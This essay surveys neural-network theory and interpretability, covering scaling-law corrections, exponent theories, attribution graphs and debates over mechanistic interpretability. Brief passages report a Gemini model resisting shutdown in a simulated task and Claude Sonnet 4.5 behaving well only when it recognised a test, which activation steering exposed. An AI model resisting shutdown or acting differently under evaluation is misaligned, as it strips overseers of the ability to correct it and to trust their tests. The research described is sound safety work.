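| | $N$ | $D$ | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla did turn out better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Those constants differ from the ones that Hoffmann's team published. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that the published formula gave about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had 20, the ratio that the team's other two methods supported. The published margins of error were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Without the original data, Besiroglu's team recovered 240 of the runs from a published graph by converting the colour of each dot back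 into a loss. Their own fit gave about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the main cause was their fitting program, which had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped too early. The original paper had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to shift the corresponding penalty by 13 per cent.

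The correction raised $E$ from 1.69 to 1.82. This mattered because theorists had already used the published constants when they tried to explain scaling. It also shows how imprecisely a formula like this can estimate a quantity beyond the range of direct measurement, such as the unpredictability of text.

The practical advice has held up better than the original constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the analysis in various ways and still supported the advice. Yet many developers now deliberately depart from it. A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but it ignores the cost of running the network afterwards. A small network trained for much longer is cheaper to run. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion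 tokens has a ratio of nearly 1,900.

The formula is less reliable for predicting the loss of much larger networks. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that it describes the original DeepMind runs well when fitted to all of them, but that its predictions get worse as the gap between the fitted runs and the predicted runs grows. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that does better in most of its tests. In one of the hardest tests, it cut the error on distant runs to about a sixth, but in another it hardly changed the error. In some of these tests, both formulas fit the data used for fitting almost perfectly, so a good fit is weak evidence that a scaling law will hold beyond the data it was fitted to.

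### Where the exponents come from

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues wrote that no theory could yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings. Two proposals from the same year for predicting them suggest different conclusions.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for data from two measurements of the text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance $n$ between them, which they find is roughly as $n^{-\beta}$ (their $\beta$ has nothing to do with Hoffmann's). In a sample of $P$ tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about $1/\sqrt P$. A network can therefore make use of earlier tokens only up to a distance of about

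$$n^*\propto P^{1/(2\beta)} .$$

The other measurement is how much the earlier tokens help. The uncertainty that remains about the next token, above the level that no amount of context would remove, falls as $n^{-\gamma}$. Putting $n^*$ into this gives

$$L-L_\infty\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)} ,$$

if the network quickly learns to use whatever lies within its reach. For a collection of simple children's stories, $\beta$ is 0.88 and $\gamma$ is 0.325. Ten times as much text should then let the network look 3.7 times as far back, which removes 35 per cent of the avoidable loss. The exponent is 0.185, and for articles from Wikipedia it is 0.141. Networks that they trained from scratch agreed with both predictions.

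This is impressive for a formula with nothing to adjust, but it has only been shown to work at a small scale. The networks used a few tens of tokens of context, while commercial models can take in more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues also had to measure $\gamma$ by training networks on the text and seeing how well they predicted it, so the formula's prediction doesn't come purely from the text. Different kinds of network gave nearly the same value of $\gamma$, which suggests that relying on trained networks matters little.

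Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the text. In their account, training time, the network's width and its depth each contribute a penalty with a fixed exponent. The penalty for time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the training time, because of the function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. The penalties for width and depth are inversely proportional to the width and the depth. The number of parameters grows as the depth times the square of the width, so doubling both multiplies the parameters by eight and halves these penalties. The exponent for size is therefore also $1/3$. Only the constants multiplying these powers would depend on the data and the design, much as a magnet's critical temperature depends on its material but its critical exponents do not.

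By contrast, Simon's group thinks the measured exponents don't look like simple fractions. The corrected Chinchilla values, 0.348 and 0.366, each have a standard error of 0.02, so they don't rule out $1/3$. The values of 0.185 and 0.141 are much further from $1/3$, but Cagnetta's group studied networks that were short of data, and Liu and Gore think large language models are mainly short of training steps. Both theories could hold in their own conditions, though Liu and Gore say theirs needs more testing. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that exponents can also change with how a network is trained and how its data is prepared, which would be a problem for any theory that predicts a single exponent.

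### Whether different networks end up alike

There is some evidence that different networks learn in similar ways, in which case theorists may not need a new theory for each one. Image generators start from random noise, and when researchers gave the same noise to generators with quite different designs, the generators produced nearly identical pictures.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. Huh and his colleagues compared how vision networks represent pictures with how language models represent the captions. The lists can't be compared directly, so they checked whether pictures that are close together for the vision network have captions that are close together for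 the language model. The agreement increased as the language models got better.

Whether neural networks' representations are converging depends on how one measures agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that wider and deeper networks can get higher agreement scores simply because of their size. To correct for this, the researchers measured how far each score exceeded the scores they got after shuffling the data to remove any real correspondence. After the correction, most of the convergence vanished on measures that compare the overall arrangement of the representations. Substantial agreement remained about which items are nearest neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are.

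*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two sorts of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is still hard to interpret. The regularity that has survived is weaker than the one Huh and his colleagues proposed. It may still help a theory of what networks learn, but a theorist can't assume that a result about the geometry of one network carries over to another.

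### The sceptics

One objection to Simon and colleagues' programme is that able people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that networks have worked well only recently, that many more researchers now study them, that experiments are quick and cheap, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. These points explain why the lack of a theory so far isn't strong evidence against one, but they give no positive reason to expect one. The case for expecting one has to rest on results such as the $2/\eta$ limit.

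Others object that theorists understand only networks far simpler than a large language model. Simon's group agrees that a theory of a whole language model would take a long time, but thinks that theories of its parts can be useful before then. The method for carrying a learning rate over from small networks to large ones is a good example. Scaling laws are a weaker example, because people found them by measurement and used them without an agreed theory of why they hold.

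Some sceptics say we need a theory of data, because a network mostly reflects what it learned from. One reply is that we need theories of both data and learning. The work on children's stories supports this, since its formula combines facts about the text with an assumption about how quickly networks learn. It also suggests that a theory of data can be shorter than the data, because two numbers were enough to predict how fast the average loss falls, even though they leave out many facts about the stories.

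### Average loss and particular abilities

A scaling law predicts the average loss over an enormous number of tokens, so a change that matters a great deal to a user may barely affect that average. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and a network goes from guessing evenly among ten digits to always being right. The loss falls by $\ln(10)/100{,}000$, or 0.000023, which is about a thousandth of the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. This change is too small to notice on a graph of the loss, and it could not have been predicted from the formula.

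Even a visible change in the loss is hard to translate into abilities. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on an examination covering dozens of subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. The formula gave reason to expect an improvement, but a drop in loss from 2.00 to 1.97 is not enough to predict how large it would be or which subjects would improve.

The deep linear network shows how a smooth average can hide sudden changes. Each component goes from almost unlearned to almost fully learned in a fairly short time. If there are thousands of components of different strengths, the network learns them at different times, and the total error falls gradually. Many theorists think that the scaling laws of language models arise in roughly this way, as networks learn common and important patterns first and rarer ones later. In the linear network, one can calculate the strength of every component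 from the data before training begins, and so predict when the network will learn it. Nobody has a comparable list of components for a language model, so people still have to test the model or examine its internals to find out whether it can multiply, or whether it will invent a legal case when a lawyer asks for a precedent.

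## What people ask for when they ask to understand a neural network

In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars after they submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. People who ask to understand a neural network after a failure like this may want different things. A scientist may want to know why language models invent facts. An engineer wants to find out what went wrong inside this model and repair it. An assessor who has to decide whether lawyers may use the model wants assurance that it won't happen again. Someone affected by a network's output, such as a loan applicant turned down by a bank, wants the reasons for one decision. A short formula would help some of these people a lot and others very little.

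### Theories and repairs

The scientist has the most obvious use for a short formula, and something close to one exists for the facts that models invent. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues considered facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. Suppose a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once. If the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy and it always gives an answer, then straight after its main training it should get at least about a fifth of such birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much remains unseen. If many of the things seen so far appeared only once, probably many more haven't appeared at all.

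This helps explain why models invent details about obscure people more often than about famous ones. But like the laws of learning mechanics, it describes an average. Nobody could use it to predict which precedent a model will make up, or to find the part of the network responsible.

An engineer who wants to repair a network needs a cause they can change. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports one in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It describes the model's activity in terms of features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. When someone asks about a person, some features push the model towards replying that it doesn't know. Features for familiar names switch these off, so the model may guess if it recognises a name but lacks the fact. To test this, the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person,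 plays. The model normally declined to answer, but when they strengthened the features for familiar names, it replied that he played chess. This account covers a tiny part of the network and contains no formula, but it identifies features an engineer could change.

Some repairs need even less understanding of the network. Neel Nanda, who worked out how a network does clock arithmetic, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His team investigated claims that Google's Gemini model had prevented people from turning it off in a simulated task. According to MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026), the team found that the model was confused about which of its instructions mattered more. The problem went away when they added an instruction that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task.

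### Assurance

An assessor wants to know about cases that haven't happened yet, and the usual way to find out is to run tests. If a fault occurs with probability $p$ each time, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. This is below 5 per cent when $p$ is more than about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

After a million tests without a fault, an assessor can be fairly confident that the fault occurs less than three times in a million. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still produce it up to 3,000 times daily.

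Regulators accept evidence of this kind for medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. But a trial is informative only if the medicine works the same way after the trial, and a language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a case of this. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its usual tests found no misbehaviour at all, which was suspiciously good. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team therefore looked for a pattern of activity that goes with being tested. They took two prompts that differed in this respect and subtracted the network's activity on one from its activity on the other, which gave a list of numbers $v$. They then ran the tests again,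 replacing the activity $h$ at each point with

$$h'=h-\alpha v ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The model now misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

Lindsey's team exposed a faulty test with only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model. They could not show from this that the model was safe, or that it would misbehave exactly 8 per cent of the time in ordinary use. They only partly suppressed its recognition of tests, and changing the model's activity can have side effects.

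A short formula for a whole network would be extremely valuable, because someone who had one might be able to prove that the network never does a certain thing. Gross and colleagues tried to prove something similar about small networks, namely how often they pick the largest number. But nobody has a formula for the networks where such a proof is most needed.

### Reasons for a decision

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, in areas such as credit, employment and education. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

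Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. But the article depends on which systems count as high-risk, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It is therefore uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before those dates.

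When a bank uses a neural network to turn down a loan applicant, she needs to know what counted against her, whether it was accurate and what she could change. She doesn't need a description of the network's weights. The bank can learn a good deal by altering her application and running the network again. It might find that she would have got the loan with another 200 euros of monthly income, with a smaller debt, or with the same income and debt but a different postcode. If the bank mentions only the income, its explanation is true but leaves out the effect of her postcode, which she would most want to challenge. She needs a fair selection of reasons, which is not necessarily a shorter list.

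A short formula would help her if the bank had used it to make the decision. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should use models that people can read for such decisions, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin and her colleagues found three rules, based on age, sex and the number of previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did. Anyone can check whether the rules were applied correctly, and object to them if they seem unjust.

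A list of rules works when the relevant facts fit in a small table, but nobody has a comparable list for reading a page of text. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites mortgage assessment as a case where the law keeps lenders from using opaque models because they must be able to explain their decisions.

### Tracing one answer

Attribution graphs, the main method in Lindsey and colleagues' paper, are meant to explain one answer at a time. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The answer alone doesn't show which.

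A single unit usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so looking at the units involved wasn't enough. The researchers instead trained a second network to imitate a large part of the first. This replacement has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages of text that activate it.

The replacement network doesn't imitate the original exactly, so for each prompt researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, that make up the difference. They also copy the original's attention, which determines how much information passes from each word to later ones. The corrected replacement then matches the original on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the method doesn't explain why the original attended to the words it did.

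With attention fixed, the features influence one another in a simple way. As the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), sets out, the total input to a feature $t$ is a sum over the earlier features and error nodes $s$,

$$\text{input}_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{st} ,$$

apart from a constant. Here $a_s$ is how active $s$ is, and $w_{st}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each product is one arrow in the graph. Suppose that the feature for saying "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for saying a capital, 0.5 directly from Dallas and 1.5 from error nodes. The total is 7, so Texas contributes 43 per cent and the shortcut from Dallas 7 per cent, while 21 per cent has no explanation. (These numbers are invented.)

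A full graph is too large to read. The researchers remove the features and arrows that contribute little, then group features with similar meanings by hand. In the simplified graph, Dallas leads to Texas, the word "capital" leads to saying a capital, and these two results together lead to "Austin". There is also a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so the model works out the answer in steps but also partly retrieves it directly.

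All of this describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas became less active, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the graph, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not lead to the capital of California.

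Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they have tried. This is their own judgement, because they have no precise measure of insight. They chose to publish successful cases and warn that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Following the example of physics or biology

The paper's title deliberately compares its subject to biology. The basic principles of evolution are simple but the organisms it produces are not, and Lindsey and colleagues think the same is true of training and trained networks. Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review for its article *The new biologists* that theirs was a biological type of analysis, "not like math or physics."

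Whether researchers take physics or biology as their model affects which experiments they do. A researcher who follows physics might train hundreds of small networks, changing one setting at a time, and look for a quantity that always comes out the same. This researcher treats the values of individual weights as initial conditions and ignores them. Researchers found in this way that the largest curvature of the loss settles at two divided by the learning rate. A researcher who follows biology is more likely to take one network, catalogue its parts, trace a pathway and disable pieces of it to find a mechanistic explanation. That explanation can be worth having even if the next network works differently.

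Neither kind of researcher would be likely to make the other's discoveries. The physicist would not have found the step from Dallas to Texas by averaging over hundreds of networks, and the biologist could not have shown that the curvature limit is general by tracing one model. The physicist also risks finding laws that leave out the abilities people care about, while the biologist risks producing case studies of a model that will soon be out of date.

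Batson's contrast is a little too sharp, as some of his own work suggests. In October 2025 Wes Gurnee, Batson and others at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line when it writes text of a fixed width. If a line has room for $w$ characters, $c$ of them are already used and the next word needs $\ell$, it should start a new line when

$$\ell>w-c .$$

The rule is short, but the model receives tokens rather than separate letters, so it has to learn how long each token is and keep a running total.

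A biologist might describe how a language model counts the characters in a line by listing features that are each active for a certain range of counts. Certain cells in a rat's brain are similarly active when the rat is in certain places. Gurnee and colleagues used a biologist's methods, but the best account of what they found is geometric and shorter. The features all lie along one curve, and the position on the curve gives the count. Parts of the network in effect rotate this curve to compare it with a similar curve for the line's width, and so detect that the end of the line is near. Inserting certain characters could make the model misjudge how much room was left.

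### A microprocessor under the microscope

Biology is a less reassuring example if its methods can fail on a machine that people already understand. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested such methods in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), two years before Kording wrote with Lillicrap about the limits of describing trained networks. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. Engineers know what each of its 3,510 transistors does. Jonas and Kording analysed the chip as though it were a brain, treating three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

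Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording similarly removed each transistor in a microprocessor in turn. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The rest affected only one or two games, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Each transistor does a small part of some general job, such as adding two binary digits, which a game may or may not need.

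Other methods also gave misleading results. The activity of some transistors was closely related to the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings. A search for the main patterns of activity did find the clock that keeps the chip in step and the signal for reading and writing memory. But none of the methods recovered the organisation an engineer would draw, with one unit that decodes instructions, another that does arithmetic and a few that store the numbers in use.

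The obvious objection is that a brain, unlike a chip, evolved, has noisy cells, and can often make up for the loss of some of them. Jonas and Kording accepted these differences but thought that methods that work on brains should tell us something useful about a much simpler system.

A better reply is that Jonas and Kording applied the methods naively. Three video games make poor experiments because each uses the chip for thousands of different things at once. A good experimenter would run a program that only adds, then one that only copies, and compare them. Replacing Texas with California was this better kind of experiment because it tested a specific idea about a specific step. Still, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment, as researchers can with the units of a neural network, and they did not understand the chip from the recordings alone.

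### Ambitious and pragmatic research

Some critics think people shouldn't attempt detailed explanations at all. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that a large model is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists study without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone did, that would suggest a far smaller model could do the same work. An explanation that keeps only the main patterns would also leave out rare cases, which are often where the danger lies.

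Critics also say that the record so far is poor. One popular technique highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, but in one test the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random numbers. In another study, a unit of the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, like a transistor that seems specific to Donkey Kong, but it responded to a quite different kind in another collection of text. Researchers studying DeepMind's Chinchilla took months to find a group of units involved in one task, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

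Hendrycks and Hiscott call it an assumption that models reason by processes people can grasp. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hypothesize in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. The California test supports this hypothesis for one prompt, but nobody knows how many other prompts it would hold for.

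Amodei's essay, written a month before Hendrycks and Hiscott's, is far more hopeful. He wants a test for AI models that works like a medical scan, finding tendencies to deceive or weaknesses that attackers could exploit. He would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, but worries that very powerful systems may arrive sooner. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

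Amodei's evidence included an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He also admitted that much was missing, since researchers had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model but he thought even a small one might contain a billion concepts. He has a commercial interest here, because he hopes Anthropic's models will have an advantage where customers need explanations.

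Researchers have since disagreed about how much of a network to try to explain. In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features. It had expected detectors built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. In the tests of Sonnet 4.5, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple subtraction. The team now prefers to choose a practical problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helps. Nanda told MIT Technology Review that the attempt to explain models fully had not "gone super well", but that much useful work doesn't require a full explanation.

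Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on networks with few connections, defends the larger goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives only his own opinion. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A proper debugger shows everything the program is doing, so it can reveal mistaken assumptions that the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model. He accepts that full understanding might be impossible. Every existing method scores zero on the field's strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones, but he takes this to mean that progress is easy to measure.

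*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to DeepMind's approach on similar grounds. It argues that researchers who keep only the methods that improve a measurement will end up with those instead of methods that produce understanding. That is a real danger, but the alternative is also risky. For years, researchers worked to make sparse autoencoders reproduce a network's activity more closely, but how closely they did so turned out to be a poor guide to whether they were useful.

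### Arguments from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that no paragraph will sum up a large language model. But most people don't need the whole model explained, so this is no reason to give up on partial accounts. An engineer who wants to stop a model from inventing facts about familiar names can use an explanation of that one fault, even if it leaves out everything else the model has learned. A partial account also doesn't have to be small enough to replace the network, so it need not lead to a smaller model.

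Their own recommendation shows this, since they favour working with broad patterns of activity instead of individual units. They report using such patterns to make models more honest and harder to attack. Lindsey's team did much the same when it subtracted the pattern that goes with being tested. These patterns are also partial accounts. The dispute is therefore less about whether to look inside a network than about how finely to divide it, which experiments can settle for each problem.

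Some defenders of interpretability underestimate the problem of complexity. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than organisms because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The cellular automaton Rule 30 is also closed and deterministic, and its definition fits on one line, yet nobody knows whether its middle column ever starts repeating. And although people built neural networks, they did not design the weights the way they designed every transistor in the 6502 microprocessor. Full access to a network makes good experiments possible, but researchers still have to think of them.

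A more serious mistake is to treat a collection of good partial accounts as assurance. Researchers can show that a pathway causes a fault by finding the pathway and changing it, but to show that nothing in the network causes the fault, they have to account for everything else, or at least put a limit on what it could do. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that even being certain of the answer to a single question about a model would require ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere that could overturn it. Networks, like brains, can also make up for the loss of a part, so a fault that disappears when researchers remove one pathway may return through another.

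Partial accounts can still reduce the risk. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2025, Nanda argued for combining them with other methods, because he thought that even recognising most of what a model is thinking most of the time would help. Suppose that ordinary tests miss a tenth of dangerous models and an examination of the internals also misses a tenth. If the failures are unrelated, only one dangerous model in a hundred gets past both checks. If both checks miss the same models, one in ten still gets through. An assessor can't tell which is true without trying both checks on models with known faults. Exercises like the one Amodei describes provide such models, although a fault that a team has planted may be easier to find than one that training produced by accident.
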